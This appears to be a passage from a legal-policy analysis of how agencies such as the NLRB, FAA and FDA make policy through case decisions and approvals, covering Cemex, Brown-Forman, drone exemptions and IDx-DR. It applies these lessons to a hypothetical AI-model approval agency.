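The Board also practices non-acquiescence. When an appeals court rejects one of its policies, the Board obeys the court in that case but often keeps applying the policy to everyone else. It expects its administrative law judges to do the same unless the Supreme Court rules otherwise. The practice is defensible because Board cases can go to any of twelve appeals courts, and if the Board dropped a policy nationwide whenever one of them disagreed, the first court to object would decide for the whole country.

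When the Board declines to follow a federal appeals court's precedent, parties may have to pay for a lawsuit to get a result the court has already announced. In the 1970s the Board openly disagreed with the Third Circuit about bargaining units for hospital maintenance workers and ruled against another hospital in the same circuit. In *Allegheny General Hospital* (1979), the Third Circuit refused to enforce that order and said the Board was not the court's equal in interpreting statutes.

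Non-acquiescence is also hard to sustain against the D.C. Circuit, because any company that loses before the Board may appeal there. In July 2026 that court rejected the Board's practice of protecting a union from removal for a time after a business changes hands, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Says NLRB 'Successor Bar' Conflicts With Labor Law*. The Board could keep applying the practice elsewhere, but employers who lost could appeal to the D.C. Circuit.

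### Which findings depend on the Board

The regular reversals probably have more to do with the Board than with adjudication. Most of the Board's major questions divide unions and employers, the two political parties have taken sides, and a new President can usually appoint a new majority within a year or two. The Food and Drug Administration, which also sets standards through individual applications, has no similar reputation for reversing them after each election. An AI agency might resemble either agency, depending on who runs it and how partisan AI safety becomes.

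The Board also benefits from hearing contested cases between two sides with opposite interests, so someone usually points out the weaknesses in each argument. An approval agency would lack this advantage, because nobody has to appear against Developer A when it applies for approval of its model. The agency's staff can question the safety case, but people who would bear the risk may not know about the application. Peck's complaint about missing facts and missing people would therefore apply with more force to such an agency, and the claim that agencies learn from disputes would be harder to support.

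Without an opposing party, an AI agency's lenient decisions might also go unappealed. Joseph observed that the limits on retroactivity protect regulated companies, and that no employer would object to the retroactive use of a more lenient standard. A union that loses before the Board can appeal. If an AI agency approved a model on weak evidence, the developer would have no reason to appeal, and its competitors might welcome the precedent.

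The Board also handles thousands of disputes a year from many kinds of workplaces, which is how it learned that hospitals were so alike. An AI agency might review many models, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, so its twenty-fifth approval could still reflect the habits of the same few developers.

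## Brown-Forman v. NLRB: the 2026 ruling against a standard made in a case

Courts have usually left the National Labor Relations Board free to make policy by deciding cases instead of issuing rules. But on March 6, 2026, the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, refused to enforce a Board order against a bourbon distillery because the order relied on a standard that the Board had announced in an earlier case about concrete-truck drivers. Two of the three judges thought the Board should have made that standard by rule.

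In the earlier case, unlike in *Excelsior*, the Board had applied its new standard to the employer in front of it. But it had also applied the old standard and reached the same result, and the distillery's case depended on that fact.

### From Gissel to Cemex

When a union loses an election, it can ask the Board to set the result aside because the employer broke the law during the campaign. The usual remedy is a second election. If the employer's conduct has frightened workers so badly that a second vote would be no fairer than the first, the Board can instead order the employer to bargain with the union.

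The Supreme Court approved such orders in *NLRB v. Gissel Packing Co.* (1969) but set conditions. Most workers must have supported the union at some point, which the union usually proves with signed cards. The Board must also find that its ordinary remedies would probably not produce a fair second election. According to the law firm Dinsmore's *NLRB Pushes Forward with Cemex*, the Board used this test for more than 50 years.

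The Board abandoned the test in a case against Cemex, a building materials company. HRD's *Ninth Circuit upholds order forcing Cemex to bargain with union* reports that at least 207 of roughly 366 drivers and driver trainers in Southern California and Las Vegas signed cards for the Teamsters union in late 2018, but that the workers voted 179 to 166 against it in March 2019. The Board found that the company had committed about two dozen violations, which Mondaq reports included threats to close plants and the firing of a prominent union supporter.

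In August 2023 the Board ordered Cemex to bargain on two separate grounds. It first applied *Gissel* and found little chance of a fair second election. It then announced a new standard and held that Cemex had to bargain under that standard too. The first ground alone would have supported the same order.

Under the new standard, when a union with majority support asks an employer for recognition, the employer must either grant it or ask for an election itself. If the employer then breaks the law seriously enough for the Board to set the election aside, it has to bargain with the union. The Board no longer asks whether a second election could be fair, which makes an order to bargain the default remedy rather than an exceptional one.

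### The order against the distillery

Brown-Forman owns the Woodford Reserve distillery in Versailles, Kentucky. In 2022 most of its workers there signed cards supporting the Teamsters. Shortly before the election, the company gave everyone a raise and free bourbon, and the union lost.

An administrative law judge found that the company had broken the law and recommended a bargaining order under both *Gissel* and *Cemex*. The Board adopted the recommendation but relied only on *Cemex*, so under *Chenery I* the court had to judge the order on that ground alone.

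The *Cemex* standard also came too late to discourage the company from giving the raises. NLRB's *Brown-Forman Corporation d/b/a Woodford Reserve Distillery*, the agency's page for the case, dates the charge against the company to November 2022, nine months before the Board announced the standard.

### The majority's two objections

The judges agreed that the company had acted unlawfully. They disagreed with the Board only about the remedy. The summary by the State Bar of Michigan (2026) quotes the two objections that Judges David McKeague and Richard Griffin made to the way the Board had created the *Cemex* standard:

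- The Board did not derive the standard from the "case-specific facts" of the *Cemex* dispute.
- The Board did not create the standard "in furtherance of resolving the parties' dispute".

On the first point, the majority complained that the Board had relied on observations about employers as a whole, drawn from decades of other cases. Nothing that happened at Cemex's plants had prompted the new default.

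The second objection follows from the Board's own reasoning. The Board had already decided that *Gissel* justified an order against Cemex, so it didn't need another standard to settle that dispute. It meant the new standard to discourage other employers from breaking the law before elections. Barton's *6th Circuit Overturns ‘Cemex’ Standard, Finds That NLRB Exceeded Adjudicatory Authority* quotes the majority calling the standard "not remedial in nature", and Proskauer quotes the phrase "rulemaking under the guise of an adjudication".

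The court therefore held that the *Cemex* standard "cannot serve as the basis for future orders" and sent the case back to the Board. Foley & Lardner's *Sixth Circuit Becomes First Federal Appeals Court to Reject NLRB Cemex Ruling* explains that the Board has to choose between a bargaining order under *Gissel* and a second election.

The law firm Benesch reports that the majority also relied on *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. For the previous forty years, judges had generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute.

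But the majority left "for another day" whether the Board misread the labor statute when it set the *Cemex* standard, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sixth Circuit Dumps NLRB's Cemex Ruling to Police Elections* (2026). So *Loper Bright* seems to have played a smaller part, supporting the judges' decision to determine for themselves the limits of the Board's power to decide cases, without deferring to the Board.

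Even this smaller part is open to question. Under *Loper Bright*, Congress may still give an agency discretion, and a court then checks only that the agency has stayed within its limits and reasoned properly. Under *Chenery II*, the choice between a rule and an order is mostly within the agency's discretion, and *Loper Bright* did not overrule that decision. The regulation in *Loper Bright* had gone through notice and comment, so the Supreme Court had no reason to discuss which policies need a rule.

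Judge Andre Mathis dissented, and Ogletree Deakins' *NLRB's Aggressive Bargaining Order Framework Rejected by Sixth Circuit as Agency Overreach* describes his disagreement with the majority over the Board's freedom to choose between rulemaking and adjudication. *Chenery II* and *Bell Aerospace* support him, since the Supreme Court did not require a rule in either case. The majority's closest precedent, cited in Bloomberg Government's *Court Skepticism Over NLRB Labor Policy Power Set to Spread*, is much weaker because the Supreme Court reversed it. In that 1968 decision, the First Circuit refused to enforce the order against Wyman-Gordon.

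### Shahriari-Parsa's critique

The most detailed criticism of the ruling came within weeks from Tascha Shahriari-Parsa, a government lawyer who enforces workers' rights laws. Writing on the labor law blog OnLabor, Shahriari-Parsa said the majority had only hinted at what its test required. Shahriari-Parsa thought it most likely meant that an agency may announce a new standard only if the standard changes the outcome of the case. The judges could not have meant that an agency may consider only the facts in the record, because that would rule out considering the law.

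That test would forbid ordinary dicta, the remarks in a decision that the result does not depend on. When an agency writes that its decision covers one situation but not another, the part about the other situation is dicta. Judges write dicta all the time. In *Brown-Forman*, the majority held that the Board had not properly used its power to decide cases, then remarked on what courts should do when the Board does use it properly.

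An outcome test would also make agencies keep using reasons they no longer believe. The majority ran into this problem when it tried to distinguish *Alstate Maintenance*, a 2019 case about an airport worker who had complained about tips in front of his colleagues. The Board had changed the standard for deciding when such a complaint counts as group action, even though the worker would have lost under the old standard too. The majority approved of the change because the old standard had been "insufficient" for the facts. Shahriari-Parsa replied that the old standard was sufficient to decide the case, so the judges could only have meant that the Board no longer found it persuasive. In *Cemex*, too, the Board could have decided the case under *Gissel* but no longer found it persuasive.

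Shahriari-Parsa would ask instead whether the agency applied the new standard to the parties in the case that announced it. This test comes from the plurality opinion in *Wyman-Gordon*, which criticized the Board for not doing so in *Excelsior*. Parties who may win or lose under a standard have a reason to argue about it, and their arguments help the agency avoid mistakes. The Board applied its new standard to Cemex, though only as a second ground for its decision, so the standard would pass this test.

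Shahriari-Parsa might add a stricter requirement that the parties have argued about the standard. *Cemex* would meet that requirement too, because the Board's General Counsel, who prosecutes its cases, had asked the Board to reconsider *Gissel* and both sides had addressed the question. *Alstate* would not meet it, because neither party had asked for the change.

Finally, Shahriari-Parsa argues that the Sixth Circuit should have enforced the order against Brown-Forman whatever it thought of *Cemex*, as the *Wyman-Gordon* plurality did with the order that relied on *Excelsior*.

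### What can be said for the majority

The majority could answer the point about *Wyman-Gordon* fairly easily. Justice Fortas enforced that order because he was sure the Board would issue it again, but no one could be sure of that here. Cemex had threatened to close plants and had fired a union supporter, while Brown-Forman had handed out raises and bourbon. The administrative law judge thought Brown-Forman's conduct was enough for a bargaining order under *Gissel*, but the Board had not said whether it agreed, so the court had good reason to send the case back.

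A narrow reading of the ruling also makes the dicta problem smaller. The majority's treatment of *Alstate* shows that it did not require every new standard to change the outcome. The law firm Faegre Drinker quotes a softer version of the test, which is whether the agency used the facts of the case to find a standard that would "better resolve the parties' dispute". And a court's dicta do not bind anyone later, whereas the Board had used the second half of *Cemex* as its only reason for an order against another company.

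This softer test has a different weakness, because an agency can satisfy it by writing a few more sentences. The Board could have explained how Cemex's threats and firings had shown it that *Gissel* was too weak, and still adopted the same standard without giving the public a chance to comment.

Shahriari-Parsa's proposal does not fully answer the majority's strongest argument. A party facing two independent grounds has less reason to fight the second, because defeating it alone would not change the outcome. The party also has trouble getting a court to review that ground. The Ninth Circuit's decision in *Cemex Construction Materials Pacific, LLC v. National Labor Relations Board* (2026) rested on *Gissel*, so the company in whose case the Board made the new standard never got a ruling on it. The employers in *Excelsior* had much the same difficulty, although they had won.

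The first objection is harder to defend. The SEC won *Chenery II* by relying on its general experience. If an agency may not draw on its experience of other cases, it loses one of the main advantages of deciding cases. The majority might respond that long experience is a good reason to write a rule, and that after 50 years of *Gissel* the Board could hardly claim the inexperience that Justice Murphy was willing to excuse. But Murphy did not make inexperience a condition of making policy through cases.

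The majority seems to have been right to send the case back, but for the wrong reason. It could have let the Board announce the standard as a second ground, while requiring the Board to defend it properly in the first case where it changed the outcome. That would have given Brown-Forman a real chance to argue against the standard.

An AI agency could easily repeat the pattern in *Cemex*. Suppose it finds that Developer A's 400 hours of adversarial testing would satisfy any sensible reading of the statute, and adds that it will treat 400 hours as the minimum. Developer A passes either way, so it has no reason to object to the minimum, which may even keep out competitors. The first developer with a reason to object would be one that had done less testing.

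### Rehearing and the other appeals courts

The Board told the Ninth Circuit, where the original *Cemex* case was still pending, that the Sixth Circuit's analysis was "flawed", as Dinsmore's *NLRB Asks Sixth Circuit to Revisit its Rejection of Cemex* reports. On May 11 it asked all the active judges of the Sixth Circuit to rehear Brown-Forman's case, and the union filed a similar request. The company replied that the decision had not created a split between appeals courts or conflicted with other courts' rulings, according to Mealey's *Distiller Objects To Rehearing Of Split 6th Circuit's NLRB Review Petition Grant* (2026).

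The court denied rehearing on June 23 and sent the case back to the Board on July 1. The NLRB page lists no petition to the Supreme Court, although the agency warns that the list is incomplete. The Board was handling the case again by late August.

No other appeals court has squarely decided whether the Board could make the *Cemex* standard in a case. The Ninth Circuit avoided the question, and *Cemex Bargaining Orders Survive Two Appeals But Cemex Fate Remains Insecure* (Bonett and McGovern, 2026) describes a similar result in the D.C. Circuit on June 10. *Supreme Court Won't Review Bargaining Order In Cemex Case* (Law360) reports that on October 19 the Court refused Cemex's request to review its loss in the Ninth Circuit. That refusal is weak evidence of the Court's view of the new standard, because the Ninth Circuit had upheld the order under the old one.

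The Supreme Court may never need to settle the matter. In September 2026 General Counsel Crystal Carey expected to ask the Board to overrule *Cemex*, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Watch This Space* (2026). If the Board agrees, other appeals courts will have fewer chances to consider the standard, and *Brown-Forman* will remain binding in four states.

The Board may have defended *Cemex* in court, even though its own General Counsel wants to abandon it, because the Board would need the same power to set policy in a case in order to overrule it. If the Board overruled *Cemex* in a case that would come out the same way under *Gissel*, an opponent could cite *Brown-Forman* against the reversal.

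### The Board's own procedural reversal

The new Republican majority's first reversal, in September 2026, also concerned the way the Board had made a policy. The policy governed when an employer may discipline workers for abusive outbursts during otherwise protected activity, such as an argument with a manager over working conditions. The Board had adopted a single test that favored employers in *General Motors* in 2020. It overruled *General Motors* in 2023, in a case against the rubber manufacturer Lion Elastomers, and returned to separate tests for different settings.

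An appeals court had sent the Lion Elastomers case back to the Board to apply *General Motors*, but in 2023 the Board overruled *General Motors* instead. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit held that the Board had exceeded its instructions and had denied the company a chance to argue about whether to change the test, HR Dive reports. On September 23, 2026, the Board overturned its 2023 decision "mostly on procedural grounds", according to Littler's *NLRB Returns to Mixed-Motive Standard for Punishment of Employee Misconduct*.

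Lion Elastomers complained that the Board had not heard from the company, a problem an agency can easily fix by telling the parties that it may change the standard and inviting them to respond. In *Brown-Forman*, the Sixth Circuit objected that the Board should have heard from the public, which requires a rulemaking.

Law360's *Trump NLRB's Unique 1st Policy Reversal Leaves Questions* reports that the Board's procedural findings may make some of its other precedents easier to challenge. *Alstate* could presumably be one of them, since neither party asked the Board to adopt that standard. The findings also left some doubt about the Board's view of the outburst tests themselves.

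### Policies that misread the statute

Several other courts rejected Board policies in 2026. Most of those rulings differ from *Brown-Forman* because they concern what the labor statute allows, a question the Sixth Circuit postponed.

In July the D.C. Circuit applied *Loper Bright* and found that the Board's "successor bar", which protects unions after a business changes hands, conflicts with the statute, Law360 reports. Law360's *Rejection Of NLRB Successor Bar Renews An Employer Tool* identifies the case as *Hospital Menonita*. In September the Second Circuit rejected the Board's *Tesla* standard, which limits employers' power to restrict union pins and clothing at work. The court told the Board to weigh the competing interests in line with a 1945 Supreme Court decision, according to Benesch. Law360's *NLRB Policy Woes Deepen As 2nd Circ. Rejects Uniform Test* links that ruling to judges'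 now closer scrutiny of agencies' legal views.

Courts have also disagreed about *Thryv*, a 2022 decision in which the Board made employers pay for a wider range of the financial losses their violations cause. Taft's *A New NLRB Majority* reports that the Fifth and Sixth Circuits found that these awards exceed the Board's statutory authority, while the Ninth Circuit upheld them.

| Board policy | What the court objected to | Would notice and comment solve it? |
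|---|---|---|
| *Cemex* bargaining orders (Sixth Circuit) | The Board made the standard in a case | Yes, though the statutory question remains |
| Outburst tests (Fifth Circuit) | The Board did not hear the company | Yes, but hearing the company in a new case could be enough |
| Successor bar (D.C. Circuit) | The policy conflicts with the statute | No |
| *Tesla* standard (Second Circuit) | The Board weighed the interests wrongly | No, unless the Board also changed the test |
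| *Thryv* awards (Fifth and Sixth Circuits) | The statute does not authorize them | No |

*Loper Bright* matters most for the last three. Before 2024, an agency that interpreted an unclear statute in a formal adjudication could often expect judges to defer to its reading. Now that reading, whether set in a precedent or a regulation, will hold up in court only if the judges agree with it.

The effect is weaker when Congress has used words that leave the agency a choice. The Supreme Court gave "appropriate" and "reasonable" as examples in *Loper Bright*, and a requirement that the risk from a frontier model be "acceptably low" would probably be another. Developer B would then struggle to persuade a judge that the statute rules out a 400-hour minimum, and would have a better chance of challenging how the agency chose that number.

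## How one approval comes to govern later applicants

When the agency in the invented example approved Developer A's model, it decided that 400 hours of adversarial testing was enough. Nobody had asked whether 250 hours was too little, so the agency did not decide that until it refused Developer B.

Agencies often let one approval govern later applicants, sometimes without discussing the choice. Agencies are legally expected to be consistent, so their early decisions carry weight in later ones. Copying can matter as much as the law, since applicants imitate whatever worked for someone else and staff reuse reasons that their superiors have already signed.

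### The duty to treat like cases alike

An agency has to treat similar cases alike or explain the difference. The Federal Communications Commission refused to renew a Florida radio station's license because the owners had helped rig television quiz shows, but it renewed the licenses of NBC, the network that broadcast the shows. In *Melody Music v. FCC* (1965), the D.C. Circuit sent the station's case back because the commission had not explained why it treated the two differently.

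An agency may also change its policy. The leading case is *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), part of a dispute over brief expletives that the Supreme Court later decided on fair notice grounds in 2012. The commission had announced a stricter policy in a case about the Golden Globe awards. According to FIRE, a free-speech group, it then found two live Fox broadcasts indecent under that policy but imposed no sanctions. An appeals court thought the commission had not justified the change.

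The Supreme Court (2009) disagreed and set a fairly easy test. An agency must show that it knows it is changing position and give good reasons for the new policy, which the statute must permit. It does not have to convince a court that the new reasons are better than the old ones. Sometimes it must also address its earlier factual findings or people's reliance on the old policy.

The AI agency could therefore drop its 400-hour figure in a later case if it acknowledged the change and gave good reasons. It might have to give a fuller explanation if it had previously found that shorter tests miss serious dangers.

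The duty of consistency helps some applicants more than others. Suppose a third developer applies with 400 hours of testing, the same level of security and the same promise to halt its model after serious incidents. It can point to Developer A's approval, and the agency will need a reason to refuse. The duty doesn't help Developer B in this way, because its application differs on the point in dispute.

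The duty doesn't force the agency to refuse Developer B, either. But a cautious official would probably find it easier to refuse, because a refusal takes only one citation. An approval requires the agency to explain why 250 hours is enough, and later applicants will quote that explanation in their own cases.

The agency also has broad discretion to decide which cases are alike. Two frontier models will differ in their abilities, safeguards and customers, so an agency that wants to distinguish them can usually find a difference. This makes the duty to treat like cases alike weaker for AI than for radio licenses. Developer B can use such differences to argue that its model needs less testing, and the agency can use them to tell the third developer that its model needs more.

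### Labeled precedents and secret ones

Some agencies choose which of their decisions count as precedent. The Board of Immigration Appeals, which hears appeals in deportation cases, publishes a small share of its decisions as precedents that immigration judges nationwide must follow. The Patent and Trademark Office labels a few of its appeal board's decisions as precedential.

An AI agency could announce that its first approvals would not be precedents and designate a precedent later, once it knew more. This would make it easier for the agency to abandon a figure from an early approval, though staff could still remember the figure and applicants could still copy it.

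Congress has also restricted secret precedents. Under 5 U.S.C. 552(a)(2), part of the Freedom of Information Act, agencies must make their final opinions and orders in adjudications public. An agency may use an order as precedent against a private party only if it has indexed and published the order, or if the party has "actual and timely notice" of its terms. The original APA of 1946 let agencies keep an order confidential for good cause, provided they did not cite it as a precedent.

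If the agency cited Developer A's approval against Developer B without having published it, Developer B would have a good objection. The agency could avoid this by sending Developer B a copy in time to respond. It could also use an unpublished approval in an applicant's favor, since the restriction covers only use against a party.

The bigger gap is that a court can enforce the restriction only when someone can detect the reliance. If staff expect 400 hours because they accepted 400 hours last time, they can write Developer B's refusal without mentioning Developer A. The same statute also limits publication by letting agencies withhold trade secrets, which matters if AI approvals are largely confidential.

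### Drone exemptions for film companies

In 2014 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let American film companies fly drones commercially for the first time. The FAA regulated drones as aircraft, so its rules required things that made little sense for them, such as an approved flight manual on board. Congress had told the FAA in 2012 to write rules for small drones, and Section 333 of the same statute allowed it to permit some low-risk flights before those rules were ready.

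Seven production companies applied together for exemptions, with the support of the Motion Picture Association of America. The FAA asked the public to comment because the requests "may set a precedent" for later commercial exemptions, according to its statement on the helicopter news site HeliHub (2014). It asked only about the petition from Astraeus Aerial, which had arrived first, because the other six companies wanted identical exemptions. The FAA's notice, *Petition for Exemption; Summary of Petition Received* (2014), described the request in one sentence and gave people 20 days to respond.

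The FAA's *Exemption No. 11062* (2014), the decision on Astraeus, reports 86 comments, with 50 in favor, 22 against and 14 neutral. Agricultural and hang-glider pilots wanted the company to have a warning issued to other pilots before filming, and the FAA made this a condition. The airline pilots' union wanted drone pilots to hold commercial certificates, but the FAA accepted private certificates after finding that the training for both covered the same basic principles.

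Several commenters said the FAA should integrate drones through a general rule instead. The FAA replied that it was writing one and that Section 333 gave it interim authority. Another commenter complained that the public could not review the petition properly because Astraeus had submitted some documents confidentially. The FAA answered, correctly, that it routinely considers confidential material, but this did not address the complaint.

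The Department of Transportation's *U.S. Transportation Secretary Foxx Announces FAA Exemptions* (2014) reported on September 25 that six of the seven companies had received exemptions. The companies had offered to use licensed private pilots, keep each drone in sight and fly only over closed sets. The FAA accepted these conditions, required an inspection before each flight and banned night flights.

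FAA head Michael Huerta said the exemptions covered those six companies, not a whole class of production, according to Next TV's *FAA OKs Exemptions for TV/Movie Drone Use*. But 40 other requests were already waiting, and the announcement encouraged other industry associations to develop manuals that would support "similar petitions".

### From six exemptions to more than 5,000

The FAA also sought comments on some early petitions for other uses but received few. A petition to inspect power equipment drew four, and one to inspect petrochemical plants drew eight.

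The FAA then stopped asking for public comment in most cases. Its regulation, *14 CFR 11.87* (2000), lets it skip comment for good cause. Two of the factors it considers are whether a grant would set a precedent and whether it has already granted identical relief. In April 2015 it began issuing "summary grants", which rely on the analysis in an earlier exemption. AviationPros' *FAA Summary Grants Speed UAS Exemptions* (2015), which carried the agency's announcement, reported that the FAA had issued 30 in one week. The agency would still do a detailed analysis and invite comments when a request was unique.

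A grant the next month to Pro Drones Canada, which wanted to inspect pipelines, wind turbines and other structures, shows how the copying worked. The company's lawyers wrote that it would accept the conditions in two earlier exemptions and that this should speed up the decision. In *Exemption No. 11524* (2015), the FAA found the request "similar in all material respects" to four earlier ones, including Astraeus's, and held that its earlier reasons also applied.

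The FAA left in three conditions for film and television work, although another condition banned the company from filming on closed sets. The leftover text did no harm, because the introductory sentence limited the three conditions to exemptions that allowed such filming, but the FAA had evidently stopped tailoring the document to the applicant.

The FAA did not publish this petition because, it wrote, the exemption "would not set a precedent". It had consulted the public in 2014 because the first exemption might set one, and once that precedent existed, it saw no need to consult anyone in 2015. This is sensible for a routine request, but it means that someone who learned about drones in 2015 had missed the main chance to object to the exemptions. Four people objected to another petition even though the FAA had not published it, and the FAA granted the exemption anyway.

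The FAA also changed the conditions of its exemptions over time. In April 2015 it began accepting recreational and sport pilot certificates, and it let pilots show a driver's license instead of a medical certificate. It announced these changes together with the summary grants, a year after the airline pilots' union had disputed the pilot qualifications. The FAA later updated an older exemption to match the conditions it had given a different company, Aeryon Labs. sUAS News' *The Federal Aviation Authority makes changes to 333 operations* (2016) reported that a single amendment had changed 5,529 exemptions.

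That amendment is hard to describe as a decision about individual applicants, because the FAA used a procedure designed for one petitioner at a time to set policy for an industry. Unlike the housing determination in *Yesler Terrace*, which covered unidentified people, the amendment affected only those on the list. It gave operators new capabilities, so none of them had much reason to sue.

### The 2016 drone rule

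The FAA proposed a general rule in February 2015, when it had granted only a few dozen exemptions, and received more than 4,600 comments on it. The final rule, *Operation and Certification of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016), appeared in the Federal Register on June 28 and took effect on August 29. By then the agency had issued thousands of exemptions, for operations it called "similar" to those the rule allowed.

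| | Astraeus exemption, September 2014 | Pro Drones exemption, May 2015 | General rule, June 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | Under 55 pounds | Under 55 pounds | Under 55 pounds |
| Maximum height | 400 feet | 400 feet | 400 feet, or within 400 feet of a structure |
| Drone must stay in sight | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flights after dark | No | No | Only at twilight, with lights |
| Pilot | Private certificate and medical certificate | Recreational or sport certificate also accepted, with a driver's license | New drone certificate, available through a written test |

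Cooley, the law firm that had represented Astraeus, wrote in *FAA Releases Small "Drone" Rule* (2016) that the rule did little to loosen the operating conditions in the exemptions. An article on JD Supra (2016) also concluded that the rule "largely tracks" those conditions.

The FAA said that its experience with exemptions helped shape the general rule. Its 2015 proposal had set the altitude limit at 500 feet, and the final rule lowered it to 400 feet, the figure in the exemptions. But the evidence probably doesn't support a stronger claim about Astraeus's influence. The 55-pound limit came from the statute, and the FAA had advised hobbyists since 1981 to keep model aircraft below 400 feet. The agency was also working on the exemptions and the rule at the same time, so the two would have looked alike even if neither had influenced the other.

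The rule made a difference to pilots, many of whom had needed a certificate for flying manned aircraft. The FAA concluded that much of the training for that certificate had little to do with drones, and it estimated that the new certificate would cost about $150. It reached its conclusion about training in a proceeding on the whole industry, while in the 2014 decision it had considered only whether a private certificate was good enough for one film company.

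Small operators gained the most from no longer needing an individual exemption. Nearly 3,000 companies had obtained exemptions, and about 90% of them had annual revenue below $1 million, according to a trade group's figures in Precision Farming Dealer. The group warned that regulating by exemption was no substitute for final rules.

Companies could continue to fly under their exemptions after the rule took effect, according to the regulation's text in Rupprecht Law's *Section 107.1 Applicability*. AIN (2016), an aviation news service, reported that an audit found the FAA had not confirmed that the holders of some 5,500 exemptions understood or followed their conditions. Copying an earlier approval makes the next one easier to issue, but it does not make the next company easier to supervise.

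### IDx-DR and De Novo classification

Section 333 did not direct the FAA to treat its first exemption as a model for later ones. In medical-device law, by contrast, Congress has provided that the first approval of a new kind of device sets requirements for later devices of that kind.

A new kind of device normally faces the Food and Drug Administration's most demanding review, premarket approval. Its maker can instead file a "De Novo" request to have that kind of device put in a lower-risk class. If the FDA chooses class II, it also sets "special controls", which are requirements for that kind of device on top of the general ones for all devices. Later makers can usually take a shorter route, called 510(k), by showing that their device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The FDA explained this in a 2018 order on a treatment for bleeding in the digestive tract, calling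 the 510(k) process "less-burdensome".

IDx-DR, an AI program that looks for diabetic eye disease, went through this process in 2018. It analyzes photographs of the retina and recommends either a referral to an eye specialist or another screening in a year. Its maker, IDx, submitted a 900-patient trial in which the program correctly identified about 87% of the patients with more than mild disease and about 90% of those without it. The FDA received the request on January 12 and granted it on April 11, according to RegDataLab's database entry for the device, *510(k) DEN180001*.

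BioCentury's *AI diagnostic software gets FDA approval for diabetic retinopathy* noted that the decision created a new classification, with IDx-DR as a "predicate", a device to which later makers can compare their own. The classification applied from April 2018, but the FDA did not add it to the published regulations until January 21, 2022, when *Medical Devices; Ophthalmic Devices; Classification of the Retinal Diagnostic Software Device* (2022) appeared in the Federal Register and took effect. The FDA issued it as a final order, without first asking for comments on a proposal.

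The FDA defined the new device type to cover more than IDx-DR. The regulation, reproduced by the medical-software consultancy Innolitics, covers prescription software with an "adaptive algorithm" that screens eye images for "retinal diseases or conditions", although IDx had tested its program for only one disease. A company whose software looks for a different retinal disease may therefore have to meet controls that the FDA wrote after studying a diabetes product.

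Some of the controls closely follow what IDx submitted. The company gave the FDA a full description of its software's technical parameters, including the algorithms, and later makers must provide one for their own software. They also need clinical performance data, a training program for the people taking the photographs, and tests of how well the training works. These requirements are fairly general, and any careful regulator would probably have asked for something similar.

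The controls also leave out the most controversial number. The regulation requires later makers to measure how often their software is right, but it does not set a passing score or require a trial of 900 patients. An AI agency following this model might require "independent adversarial testing suited to the model's risks" without specifying the 400 hours.

IDx's results still matter to later makers, who have to show that their device is substantially equivalent to an earlier one. A program that missed many more cases than IDx-DR would have trouble showing this, whatever the regulation said. AEYE Health went through the process in November 2022 with software for the same disease. According to Innolitics' *K221183*, the FDA reviewed the software under the same regulation and special controls, and a study found that novices could operate it.

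A maker that cannot meet the special controls can apply for premarket approval or, if its product is different enough, make its own De Novo request. Both routes are slower and more expensive than copying IDx-DR, but they let the company argue for a different standard in its own proceeding, an opportunity Developer B would also want.

The arrangement also avoids most of the trouble the National Labor Relations Board had in *Excelsior*. IDx had to comply with the special controls too, so the FDA did not exempt the first party. More important, Congress told the agency to classify this kind of device by order. The usual complaint that the agency should have made a rule would therefore fail, and a later maker would have to challenge the statute or the particular controls.

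### E-cigarettes and standards made through refusals

The e-cigarette companies in *Wages and White Lion* had no approval to copy, only the FDA's guidance and a vague statutory test. They learned how the FDA would apply that test to flavored products when it refused their applications.

Wiggin's *Supreme Court Update* (2025), a law firm's summary, reports that the FDA refused more than a million applications in 2021. The agency could hardly have reasoned through each one from scratch. It defended its failure to read these companies' marketing plans by pointing to similar plans it had already rejected, in effect using its earlier refusals to predict the result for these companies.

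Howe reports in *Court tosses out lower-court ruling against FDA in flavored vape dispute* that the full Fifth Circuit accused the FDA of a "regulatory switcheroo". The court thought the agency had told vape companies what to submit and then rejected their applications for not including something else.

The Supreme Court applied the test from the 2009 *Fox* decision and first asked whether the FDA had changed its position. It compared the refusals with the FDA's guidance on three subjects: the kinds of scientific studies the FDA wanted, comparisons between flavored and tobacco-flavored products, and the treatment of different types of device. It found the refusals consistent enough with the guidance on all three. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion* (2025) reports that the Court held the FDA did not violate the "change-in-position doctrine".

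This result rewards agencies for giving vague guidance. The FDA had avoided saying exactly what evidence would be enough, so it had little to contradict. Justice Alito wrote in his opinion that the agency was still working out its position and was unable or unwilling to tell applicants precisely what to provide. In a separate concurrence (Supreme Court docket *No. 23-1038*, 2025), Justice Sotomayor objected to that description. She thought the FDA had held a consistent position and had reasonably left companies some flexibility in how to meet it.

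The FDA won because it had not contradicted itself. The Court did not treat the lack of a precise standard as a reason to overturn the refusals, and it did not decide whether the agency could make its standard by refusing applications.

The open question is harder under the tobacco statute than under the APA alone, because the statute requires notice and comment when the FDA adopts a general product standard, such as a ban on a flavor. A company could argue that refusing nearly every flavored product amounts to such a ban. The FDA could answer that it was still judging each application individually and that a company with better studies might succeed. Congress could create the same dispute in an AI statute if it let an agency both approve individual models and set general safety standards by rule.

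The Fifth Circuit used the wrong standard to decide whether the FDA's failure to consider the marketing plans was harmless, so the Court sent that question back, according to SCOTUSblog's *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC*. The answer affects any agency that relies on patterns from earlier cases. If courts excuse an agency for ignoring material it has seen elsewhere, the agency may never consider what makes an unusual applicant different.

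### What bound later applicants

| | Drone exemptions | IDx-DR | E-cigarettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who the agency heard first | 86 commenters, on one of seven petitions | The maker | Each applicant, through its own application |
| What held later applicants | Earlier conditions, mainly because copying them was fastest | Special controls and comparison with an earlier device | The evidence standard the FDA applied in its refusals |
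| Whether a general rule followed | Yes, in 2016, after comments from the public | The FDA codified the controls in 2022, without asking for comments first | No rule on flavor comparisons by the time of the 2025 ruling |

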